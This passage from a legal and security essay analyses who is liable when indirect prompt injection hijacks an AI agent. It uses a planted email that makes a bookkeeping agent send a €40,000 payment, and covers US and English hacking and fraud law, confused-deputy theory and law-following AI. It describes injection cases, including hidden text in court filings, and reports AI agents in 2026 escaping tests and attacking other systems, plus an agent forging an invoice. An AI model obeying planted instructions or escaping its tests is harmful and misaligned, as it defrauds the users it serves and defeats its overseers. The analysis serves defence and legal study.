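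The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), is an awkward fit for the hijacking of an AI agent. Three of its offences could apply.

| Provision | What a defendant must do | Fit with a planted email |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access, and so obtain information | Better for stolen customer records than for a payment |
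| (a)(4) | Knowingly gain such access with intent to defraud, further the fraud and obtain something of value | Good for the payment, if the attacker accessed a computer |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally cause damage without authorization | No access needed, but a payment may not count as damage |

The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of unauthorized access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, searched a police database in return for money from a man taking part in an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, though not for this purpose, and the court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot access a computer system, or a particular area within it, and a bad motive does not make permitted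 access unauthorized.

Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that this test misses indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in their own content and never enters the victim's system. The AI agent does enter it, but with valid credentials and the user's permission. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has accessed a system, or part of one, that was closed to them. Khanna wants Congress to amend the statute so that a person exceeds authorized access by making an authorized system act outside its user's objectives.

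The argument works only if a court considers the attacker and the AI agent separately. The firm never authorized the attacker to use its mailbox or bank account. If a court attributes the agent's access to the attacker, that access is therefore unauthorized, and *Van Buren*, which concerned someone with a valid login, is not much of an obstacle. Section 2(b) offers a way to attribute it, because the attacker willfully caused the agent to open the mailbox and make the payment, and both acts would have been unauthorized had the attacker done them directly.

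Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, are more cautious. They conclude that there is a reasonable case that prompt injection violates the statute, but that indirect injection is harder to prosecute because the person who "accesses" the system appears to be an innocent user who did not mean to retrieve a hostile instruction. When discussing attackers who plant text knowing that a developer will train a model on it, they consider the theory that this user is merely a "tool or conduit" for the attacker. They call the theory novel and say a court might not accept it.

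The attacker's state of mind is easier to prove. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. The article mainly covers incidents in 2026 in which AI companies' own agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not use the statute in its present form for those incidents, in which no human had directed the agents to attack. Johnson contrasts them with cases in which a bot acts for a criminal and the people who intended to profit could face charges. The bookkeeping attacker is much closer to that criminal, and knows that the firm has not given strangers permission to use its bank account.

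### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection is named after, supports a wider reading of the statute. Khanna notes that the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal" because it violates shared norms about the proper way to get information from a server. Kerr holds this view even though the attacker enters the database command in a field that the website invites visitors to use.

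Much the same is true of the planted email. Anyone, including the attacker, may write to the address where the firm receives invoices, but that permission doesn't extend to spending the firm's money. On Kerr's approach, a court would look at the purpose of the suppliers' mailbox, which is for invoices and correspondence.

The comparison is weaker if a closed gate must be a technical barrier. As David C pointed out, current models enforce no such barrier between instructions and data, so an attacker could say that there was nothing to bypass. *Van Buren* does not settle the matter. Albert and colleagues find passages in it that suggest a person must enter a forbidden area of a computer, and others that suggest obtaining information located there is enough. They compare a direct prompt injection to a thief who speaks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret,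 and so obtains it without entering the house.

### Damage without access

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) avoids the problem of access. One court has read "program, information, code, or command" to mean something a person can send to a computer to make it do something, and a planted instruction fits that description well. Albert and colleagues point out that an innocent user may be the one who passes the text to the model. This problem seems more serious for text on a web page than for an email the attacker sent directly to the firm.

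The difficulty is showing damage, which the statute defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Courts interpret this broadly when an attack disrupts a system. In *Pulte Homes*, a federal appeals court found that a labour union could have caused damage by sending a company so many emails and calls that the company could not use its systems normally. But courts generally do not count disclosure of information alone as damage. An email that made the bookkeeping agent delete the firm's invoices would clearly cause damage. A single payment leaves the mailbox and the bank connection working as before, so the prosecutor would have to argue that a false entry in the payment records impairs the integrity of the firm's data, which is possible but less natural.

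An attacker might also claim that a sentence in plain English is protected speech. Albert and colleagues discuss a Boston transit authority's attempt to use this provision against students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. At a hearing in 2008, the judge doubted that the provision covered giving information to an audience, and the case later settled. A free-speech defence might help a researcher who publishes an example of a prompt injection. It seems weak for an email meant to move money, since the US Constitution does not protect fraud.

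### Simpler charges

For the €40,000 payment, ordinary fraud law may be enough. Under section 2 of England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The Act covers representations submitted to a system or device that responds to communications, with or without human intervention. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was deceived or that money moved, so the attacker could be guilty even if the AI agent ignored the email. American wire fraud also does not require the scheme to succeed.

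Both offences depend on what the email says. In version (b), it falsely states that a supplier has changed banks. A bare order to pay €40,000 contains no statement of fact, although a prosecutor could argue that it falsely implies a right to give the order. Theft is another possible charge, but lawyers have long argued about whether someone who causes a bank transfer takes property that belonged to the victim.

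English hacking law also avoids some of the American difficulties. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. An attacker who makes the bookkeeping service open a mailbox has caused a computer to perform a function, regardless of who holds the login.

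No prosecution for hijacking another person's AI agent appears to have been reported yet, so all of this remains untested. The nearest decisions concern hidden text in court documents. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the case of Matthew Elliott, who represented himself in a Connecticut court and filed motions containing white text on a white background that instructed any AI system reviewing them to agree with him. The judge noticed the odd gaps while reading on paper, found that Elliott had acted deliberately and withdrew his right to file electronically. A Brazilian court had earlier fined two lawyers 10% of the value of a claim for a similar trick. These were sanctions for misleading a court, not criminal convictions, but in both cases the judges treated the planted text as the misconduct of the person who planted it.

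### When the attacker has no particular victim in mind

The bookkeeping attacker chose a firm and an amount, but Elliott wrote for any AI system that might read his filings. Someone who plants text on a public web page usually knows even less about who will read it. Not knowing who will read the text is not in itself a defence. A person who leaves a bomb in a station intends to kill, even if they cannot name the victims. In the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, which Krook uses to explain innocent agency, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, meaning to kill her, and she passed it to their child, who died. He was guilty of murdering the child. For hacking, the Computer Misuse Act states explicitly that the intent need not concern any particular computer, program or data.

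Holding people responsible is harder when they intended something milder than what happened. Google found many kinds of injection on public websites, including text meant to add context to AI summaries, promote one business over its competitors or keep AI agents away. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also lists pranks, such as an instruction to "tweet like a bird", alongside attempts to steal access keys or delete files.

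Suppose a shop owner plants text telling AI assistants to favour the shop's coffee machines. A chatbot that reads it recommends one. An office's purchasing agent, which has a company card, orders forty. The owner wrote the same words in both cases, but they did more harm in the second because the agent had permissions the owner knew nothing about. The owner wanted a recommendation, so it is hard to say they procured an unauthorised purchase. They may have misled customers, but the office's loss is much larger than anything the owner had in mind.

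Krook addresses a related problem, in which a user's AI agent goes further than the user wanted, and suggests that a user who sets out to commit one crime is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. That resembles the English law of accessories before 2016, when the Supreme Court held in *Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intention. An attacker who carelessly plants instructions for an agent could be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness. But the US offence of recklessly causing damage, section 1030(a)(5)(B), also requires intentional access without authorization, so a court would still have to decide who accessed the system.

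Sometimes the person who plants the text is not the wrongdoer. According to a report reproduced in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, researchers at the security company Tracebit placed injections next to passwords and keys in cloud storage. When a hostile AI agent came to steal the secrets, the injected text often caused it to shut down. The defender deliberately changed what someone else's agent did, but the person who sent the agent was the one committing a crime.

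### The parties the instrument view leaves out

Under the instrument view, the attacker is the only culprit and is responsible for everything the AI agent did. The view provides no standard for judging the conduct of the deployer or the developer. Neither intended the theft, so on this view neither took part in it. They may still owe the firm compensation under other rules, just as a warehouse company may have to pay for stolen goods if it left the doors unlocked.

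Even after a successful prosecution, the bookkeeping service's AI agent would go on reading strangers' emails every Monday with the power to send the firm's money to any account.

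## The agent as confused deputy: faulting the way authority was granted

The €40,000 payment required an attacker, but it also required someone to have connected a mailbox that anyone can write to with a tool that can pay any recipient. In computer security, the bookkeeping agent might therefore be called a "confused deputy".

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. It tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. They could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to.

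Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT. Both STAT and the compiler were in a system directory called SYSX. To let the compiler write to STAT, the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then tried to open BILL for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

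Hardy asks who is to blame but never says whether the customer meant any harm. He clears the code that wrote the debugging output, because it was correct until the staff added the licence. To notice the problem, the staff would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

The obvious patches did not work well. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse to write only to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Changing the operating system's rules was no easier, because new permissions created holes in secure programs and new restrictions broke working ones. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions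 for opening a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Two sources of authority

Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer lent it their permissions by running it, and Tymshare gave it the licence. The compiler needed Tymshare's permission to write the statistics and the customer's permission to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which permission to use.

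A file name carries no permission. Anyone can type "BILL", including a customer who is not allowed to access the file. When the compiler passed the name on, it combined the customer's choice of file with Tymshare's permission to write to it.

The licence was also broader than necessary, since it covered all of SYSX when the compiler needed only STAT. A narrower licence would have protected the bills, but Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too. A customer could have named STAT as the file for the debugging output, and the compiler would have destroyed the statistics using a permission it needed.

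Tymshare first added a command that let a program "switch hats", or specify whose authority it was using. A request to open BILL with the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed to choose among more than two authorities, and the command did not cover permissions for things other than files.

### How capabilities remove the fault

Many operating systems protect files with access control lists. The system keeps a list of who may use each file and checks it when a program requests the file by name. A capability, by contrast, is a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. A program cannot create a capability from a name and has to get one from a user or program that already has it.

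In Hardy's solution, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging output. The compiler writes each output using the capability supplied for it. A customer who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for that file to give the compiler, so the attack cannot start. The compiler does not need to check anything or know the files' names.

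Unix systems already have something similar. When a program opens a file, it receives a handle that refers to that file and records whether the program can read it, write to it or both. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the handle to the compiler, so the compiler never receives a name that could refer to the wrong file.

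In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this property "no designation without authority". They argue that access control lists cannot have it, because a program has to refer to a file by a name that is separate from the list. They accept that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. For example, a program that holds several capabilities can still become a confused deputy if it tries each one until a request succeeds.

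### Whether a planted email creates a confused deputy

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal definition for AI agents. They represent a system's permissions as a set R of pairs, where (s, t) is in R if s may access t. A confused deputy attack occurs when an AI agent accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

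In one example, an employee asks an AI agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has logged in properly but has no permission to open the personnel database. The agent has permission, so it opens the database and answers.

The bookkeeping attack does not fit this definition. The agent's user, the accounts manager, is allowed to make payments from the firm's account, so the user already had the permission that the agent used. The instruction also came from a stranger, whereas the employee who asked about salaries was the agent's real user.

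Siu and colleagues put attacks like this one in a separate category, indirect prompt injection, with two conditions. The agent must have followed an instruction from a source that the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action must not serve the user's task. If S is the set of authenticated sources and H(a) equals 1 when action a serves the task and 0 when it does not, the conditions are

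source ∉ S and H(a) = 0.

They include the second condition because an AI agent often should do what a stranger's text says. If a user asks for help with an online recipe, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from a stranger, and the agent does nothing wrong by following it.

H describes what a perfect defence would need to know, and nobody has a program that computes it reliably. In some cases it is also hard to say what H should be. Siu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to order the ingredients for dinner, and a recipe page containing an instruction to use a particular one of the user's payment methods. They consider this a violation even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user should choose how to pay. Yet their final formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would seem to allow this one.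 Version (b) raises the same problem, because the planted email looks like a notice of a supplier's new bank details, and the user asked the agent to pay suppliers.

Many writers use "confused deputy" for both kinds of attack. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it as the manipulation of an authorised AI agent through injected content. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries co-wrote, applies the term both to a low-privileged user who manipulates a high-privileged agent and to an outsider who takes over a tool connected to a company's procurement agent.

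Some capability specialists object to loose uses of the term. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Miller started, Alan Karp defines it more strictly: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." The planted email is a borderline case under this definition, because the attacker designated the account that received the money but the deployer had already connected the account it came from.

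The wider usage seems reasonable, because in both kinds of attack a program uses its authority for someone who has none. But the remedies differ. The salary agent's deployer can make it act with the permissions of the employee who is asking. The same change would not have helped the firm, because the accounts manager's own permissions were enough to make the payment.

### Payments and the limits of capabilities

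Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. They call a program free of such attacks if, for every item the attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot influence what the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly.

Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker chooses the item, as Tymshare's customer did. They can fail when the program already holds the right capability and the attacker influences only the value it writes. Rajani and colleagues give the example of a web server that writes a visitor's text into a protected database, as in SQL injection.

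The bookkeeping agent is more like this web server than like the compiler. It needs access to the firm's bank account to do its job, and the attacker only had to supply an amount and a destination. Even if that access had been granted as a capability, the agent could still have sent the money.

The firm could instead have given the agent a narrower capability for each approved supplier, good only for payments to that supplier's account. An unfamiliar account number in an email would then have been useless, like the name "BILL" typed by a customer with no capability for the file. *DelegateGuard* (2026) and *AGENTCAP* (2026) adapt capabilities to AI agents. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could still inflate an invoice.

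Rajani and colleagues propose a system that labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks the program from writing low-trust values to protected places. To catch every attack, the system also has to track indirect influence. For example, a program might write either 41 or 42 depending on a setting the attacker controls, without copying anything the attacker wrote.

That standard is hard for a language model to meet, because any text in the stream can influence what it writes next. Once the bookkeeping agent had read a supplier's email, a strict system would have to treat all the agent's later payments as suspect.

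Some of this influence is legitimate. Tymshare's customers affected their own bills, since a longer program could cost more to compile. Rajani and colleagues let the programmer "endorse" such a step, which exempts it from the rule. Similarly, a supplier's invoice should affect how much the firm pays. Somebody still has to decide which details of a payment an email may determine, and these should probably not include an account number the firm has never used before.

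### Why a language model is harder to fix than a compiler

In December 2025, David C argued that security teams should think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but cannot remove the weakness from a language model.

He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which has a reliable remedy, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with gaps and, separately, the visitor's text to fill them. The database parses the command before it handles the text, so if a visitor types a command into the username field, the database treats it as a username.

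This works because a database handles commands and data in different ways. A language model receives an email and the user's request in the same stream, with no separate place for data. Training a model to rank instructions, marking the email as data or scanning it for suspicious phrases can make attacks harder, but David C thinks such measures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He recommends designing each system as if an attacker could use any tool the model can use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

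Models differ greatly in how easily planted text misleads them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The cheaper models, which companies might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the developers' flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, while a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The choice of model therefore matters, but these results don't refute David C., because passing a fixed set of tests is easier than resisting people who keep inventing new attacks. The attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' competition eventually beat every model.

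The argument also concerns only the model, but a deployer can put ordinary software between the model and the bank. Mellafe Zuvic examined three popular toolkits for building AI agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a deployer choose which tools the model can use. By default, none of them checks whether a particular call, with its amount and account number, is allowed, so an attacker's account number passes if it is in the right format.

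In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. A separate program that checked the account against a list of verified accounts refused the same call. The list has to come from a source the model cannot influence, or a planted email could get the attacker's account added to it.

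### Who is at fault

On the confused-deputy view, the fault lies with whoever gave a program wide authority and then let untrusted people influence how the program used it. Assigning fault this way does not require a theory of the AI agent's mind, just as it does not require attributing beliefs about the billing file to Tymshare's compiler.

In the bookkeeping example, the fault is mainly the deployer's. A mailbox open to strangers is a much smaller risk if the agent reading it can only sort the mail, and a payment tool is much safer if only the accounts manager can direct it. The deployer gave one agent both and required no approval for new accounts. The firm may share the fault if it understood the risk and still gave the service unrestricted access to its bank account. The makers of a toolkit that carries out any well-formed call by default may also share it.

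The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes how an organisation can get into this position. To avoid delays, a company gives its procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. The agencies advise organisations never to give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access.

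An arrangement can be bad without anyone having been careless. Tymshare's staff had a sensible reason to grant the licence, and the consequences were hard to foresee. A deployer in 2026 has less of an excuse, because security agencies have published warnings about this combination. The attacker is still to blame, even when the deployer's design is also at fault.

### The four versions of the payment

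The diagnosis of the payment is the same in all four versions because each time the deployer let a stranger's email determine where the firm's money went.

The view is most convincing in version (a), where the planted text appears to come from the accounts manager. Criticising the model for missing a clue that was not in the stream would be pointless. But the deployer's software fetched the text from the mailbox, so it could have recorded where the text came from and blocked it from authorising a payment.

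Version (b) is harder for the deployer to prevent, because suppliers do change banks and the firm wants its agent to read their emails. A blanket rule against acting on text from strangers would make the service useless. The deployer's mistake was to treat the email as enough proof, when someone could have confirmed the change by calling the supplier on a number the firm already had.

The word "confused" fits version (c) poorly, because Hardy's compiler could not distinguish the customer's authority from Tymshare's, whereas the model correctly identifies in its reasoning where the request came from. This makes no difference on the confused-deputy view, because the deployer's software would have sent the money regardless of the model's reasoning.

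In version (d), the view explains the payment but does little to explain the forged invoice. A bookkeeping agent needs permission to create documents, and that permission alone lets it forge an invoice. If the accounts manager asked for the same forgery, there would be no confused deputy, because the manager is entitled to use the agent to create documents. The forgery would still be a crime even though everyone had the necessary permissions.

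### Deceived agents and willing ones

Version (d) points to a serious objection, which is that the confused-deputy view treats an agent that could not have detected the trick in the same way as one that went along with an obvious crime. Suppose one clerk pays a false invoice because a convincing letter deceived them, and another forges an invoice after reading that it is meant to mislead the auditors. Their employer might give the first clerk some training, but would probably dismiss the second and call the police. The same difference between AI agents could matter a great deal to the deployer, because an agent that forges documents for a stranger might also forge them for its own user.

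A security engineer can reply that this indifference is useful. Mellafe Zuvic points out that an outside check works the same way whatever caused the model to make the call. The check blocks a payment to the attacker's account whether the cause was a planted email or a hidden trigger that someone trained into the model, and the deployer does not have to find out what went on inside the model first.

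Rajani and colleagues distinguish a confused deputy from one that acts for someone else on purpose, but the purpose is the programmer's: the programmer marks in advance a section of the code that may act on another person's behalf. This distinction doesn't settle whether a language model that forged an invoice was deceived or willing.

The engineer's reply works well for actions that a deployer can define in advance, such as payments to approved accounts, but less well when the agent does harm through what it writes. Mellafe Zuvic's check applies to tool calls and does not restrict the text a model sends its user. A bookkeeping agent can mislead an auditor with a few false sentences, and the deployer cannot stop it from writing sentences without making it useless. Preventing this kind of harm depends a good deal on whether the model itself refuses.

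## The agent as actor: holding it to a standard of conduct

When a clerk pays a false invoice, the employer usually wants to know whether the clerk should have noticed. If the forgery was excellent, the employer may tighten the approval rules without disciplining the clerk. If the supplier's name was misspelled and the bank account was in a country where the supplier has no office, the employer will probably reprimand the clerk. On the actor view, people should judge a hijacked agent the same way, by comparing what it did with what a competent and honest clerk would have done with the same email.

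The fraudster and whoever set the payment rules may also be at fault, but their fault does not settle whether the employer should keep the clerk.

### Why an AI agent is not like a knife

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguish an actor from a tool by its ability to reason about a rule and change its behaviour to comply. This distinction offers a reply to the objection that an AI agent is a tool, and that nobody judges a tool's conduct. They agree that after a stabbing we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its own blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

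AI agents can do this to some extent, and those in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory refused some requests. Developers also write rules of conduct for their models, which would be pointless for a tool that couldn't follow them. Krook calls AI agents actors for the simpler reason that they can carry out tasks, such as buying a train ticket from Paris to London, rather than just telling you which train is best, as a chatbot can.

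O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies could give important work to AI agents that have none of the duties of the people who used to do it. If a human bookkeeper owes a client reasonable care, the client should not lose that protection because the bookkeeping company has replaced its staff with software.

OpenAI has compared prompt injection with social engineering, the security industry's term for manipulating people into giving away money or access. The comparison suits version (b) of the payment, where a false story about a new bank and a deadline might fool a person too. It suits invisible text less well, because a human clerk could not see the text and so would not act on it. Companies defend against social engineering by training staff and limiting what each of them can do, but some frauds still succeed, and the comparison does not settle who should bear the loss.

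### What a competent clerk would have noticed

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and cognitive capabilities would have expected the harm. This test is close to the employer's question.

It is unclear what "capabilities" should include. A model can compare an email with years of a supplier's correspondence in seconds, so perhaps it should notice more than a clerk would. But a model can also be much more suggestible than a clerk. If that weakness counts as one of its capabilities, the test excuses almost every hijacking, because an equally suggestible person would have paid too. English courts avoid a similar problem by holding learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver. A pedestrian's injuries are no less serious because the driver was a beginner, and a firm that has lost €40,000 could likewise argue that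 its loss is no smaller because the agent was suggestible.

Even a competent human may be the wrong standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws made for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a human does them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. A clerk who falls for one false invoice in ten years is doing well. If a model erred at the same rate in each of 100,000 firms, it would pay a fraudster about once an hour. Its mistakes would also tend to cluster, because an email that fools one copy of a model will probably fool others.

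### Judging, blaming and punishing

People who call an AI agent an actor might mean that we can judge it, that we can blame it, or that we can punish it, and each of these claims needs its own argument.

People can judge an AI agent with only a standard of conduct and a record of what it did. Blaming the agent also means holding a failure against it, which normally assumes that it understood what it was doing and could have done otherwise. Punishment imposes something unwelcome in response to a wrong, so it requires someone with something to lose.

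Judging someone's conduct, blaming them and punishing them are separate for humans too. A trainee who has never heard of invoice fraud may fall short of the standard, but most of the blame belongs to whoever should have trained them. If a clerk helps a fraudster and dies before anyone finds out, the employer can still judge and blame the clerk but can't punish them.

Krook describes a criminal case in which the difference matters. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook thinks a human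 who had written those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Anyone can judge that the replies were terrible, whether or not the chatbot is something that can be blamed.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) claims only that an AI agent's conduct can be judged, since its actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever its legal status. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* calls it premature to hold AI systems directly accountable, because they lack self-awareness and cannot set their own purpose. This is an argument against blame and punishment rather than against judging conduct, so both works could be right. Krook considers making AI agents themselves responsible for crimes but finds the idea unsatisfying for practical reasons.

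### Legal duties without legal personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors". An entity is a legal actor if the law attributes actions to the entity itself and imposes duties on it. A legal person, such as a human adult or a company, has rights as well as duties, but the two don't always go together. For example, a patient in a coma has rights but few duties. The proposal would give AI agents duties without rights. They acknowledge that slavery is the historical example of this combination, and say that it is not a model to follow.

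Their main concern is the "AI henchman", an AI agent that is loyal to the person it works for and breaks the law whenever this seems useful and safe. A law-following AI would refuse to break the law in this way. They give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, the rules on compensation for harm, and do not insist that the AI obey every law. Their case is strongest for AI agents that do the work of government officials, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits.

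Unlike a henchman, a hijacked agent is disloyal to its user, and its act would often be legal if the claims in the hijacker's email were true. A general commitment to obey the law would not stop an AI agent from paying an invoice it believes is from a supplier. The agent would need something more like a duty of care, which requires checking that the invoice is genuine.

The consequences would fall on developers, deployers and users rather than on the AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues list several possible rules. Developers could have a duty to take reasonable care that their AI agents follow the law. Deployers could be strictly liable (liable without fault) if their agents do not, and users could be liable for knowingly using an agent that does not follow the law. In some high-stakes settings, an AI agent would have to pass a test before anyone could deploy it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave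 open who should pay when an AI agent that generally follows the law breaks it on one occasion, as would probably happen in many hijackings.

Developers could adopt the standard without waiting for legislation. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, use "law-following AI" partly to mean a kind of technology that might be worth building, whatever duties the law imposes.

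### Treating the AI agent's conduct as a company's

Another proposal would hold a company liable for its AI agent's conduct as if the agent were an employee. A company can act only through others, and under American law it can be guilty of crimes its employees commit. But as a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) explains, an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state of its own, so a company that replaces employees with algorithms may escape liability for the same misconduct.

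*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) proposed to close this gap by treating what a company's algorithms do as the company's own conduct. The law attributes employees' conduct to a company because the company controls it, benefits from it and is in the best position to correct it. Diamantis argues that the same reasons apply to algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) added a test, under which a company "employs" an algorithm if the company substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it.

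The bookkeeping agent could have more than one employer under this test. The deployer writes its standing instructions and earns a fee, while the firm decides how much access to give it and saves a clerk's wages. In most disputes the deployer seems the better candidate for employer, because it can change how the agent behaves.

The proposal works better for compensation than for criminal law. A deceived clerk who pays a false invoice has committed no crime, so in versions (a) and (b) there is none to attribute to an employer. In version (d) the forgery would be a crime if a clerk did it knowingly. But the American rule covers employees who act within the scope of their job and for the company's benefit, and this forgery benefits the attacker. The deployer's carelessness, or the AI agent's, would be easier to establish in a civil claim, though even there the details are unsettled. Diamantis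 (2023) found in *Vicarious Liability for AI* that most available models for holding companies liable for algorithms failed the criteria such a model should meet.

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) calls the employee proposal an "elegant repair" but raises several objections. If a company is guilty of whatever its AI agent does, it makes no difference whether the company took every precaution or none. A court would also need to find a guilty state of mind, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe thinks this could be difficult to prove.

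Slabe would instead create an offence of failing to prevent harm, based on British laws about bribery and fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe mainly has in mind the 2026 incidents in which AI companies' own systems attacked other organisations. The offence fits the bookkeeping case less well, because one company developed the model and another deployed it. A single loss of €40,000 might also fall below the threshold.

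### Using the AI agent's behaviour as evidence about people

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) examines an AI system's conduct closely, but only to assess the people responsible for the system. It proposes a substitute for each of three things that courts normally look for in a human defendant.

A court would look for intent in the goals people built into the system. If the deployer tuned the bookkeeping agent to clear every invoice by Monday evening and penalised it for asking questions, that would be evidence that the deployer put speed ahead of care.

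To decide whether a loss was foreseeable, a court would look at what the system could predict. If a filter had marked the planted email as a likely attack and the deployer's software still sent the payment, the deployer could hardly call the loss unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang compare records of such warnings to a manufacturer's internal safety reports, which American courts already accept as evidence of what the manufacturer knew.

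For care, a court would look at the safeguards. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if they omit a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose it costs €5 of staff time to confirm a supplier's new bank account by telephone, and one request in 2,000 is a fraud that would cost €40,000. The expected loss is €40,000 / 2,000 = €20 per request. Since €5 is less than €20, a deployer who leaves out the call is negligent, at least if the call would catch nearly every fraud.

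A machine's behaviour can be traced back to its makers. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Its sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and carried out a standard manoeuvre to pull over. There was no driver to blame, so investigators had to look for the fault in the car's design.

Mukherjee and Chang apply their method to jailbreaks. They hold the user mainly responsible if the user defeats robust safeguards with a malicious prompt. They hold the developer mainly responsible if it releases a system whose safeguards are known to fail under predictable conditions and an innocent request then leads to harm. A hijacking combines the two cases, since the user's request is innocent but a stranger supplies a malicious prompt. Mukherjee and Chang would probably still assign responsibility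 based on the safeguards, because a deployer can foresee prompt injection.

This is the most cautious version of the actor view, and it overlaps with the instrument view. Mukherjee and Chang themselves describe an AI system as the "quintessential 'innocent agent'" in criminal law. They also accept that some harm will be nobody's fault. If the deployer took every reasonable precaution and the attacker has disappeared, the firm would bear the loss.

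### Nobody to punish, and someone to hide behind

One objection to the actor view is that a standard of conduct is meaningless without a penalty for breaking it. A clerk who fears dismissal checks the invoices, but a model has no wages or reputation to lose.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that sanctions are only one way to get compliance. A speed bump slows drivers down without fining them, and developers can similarly build an AI agent to follow rules. Drawing on Hart, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests going further and designing AI systems to accept the law as a standard for their actions, rather than to obey only when they expect to be caught and penalized.

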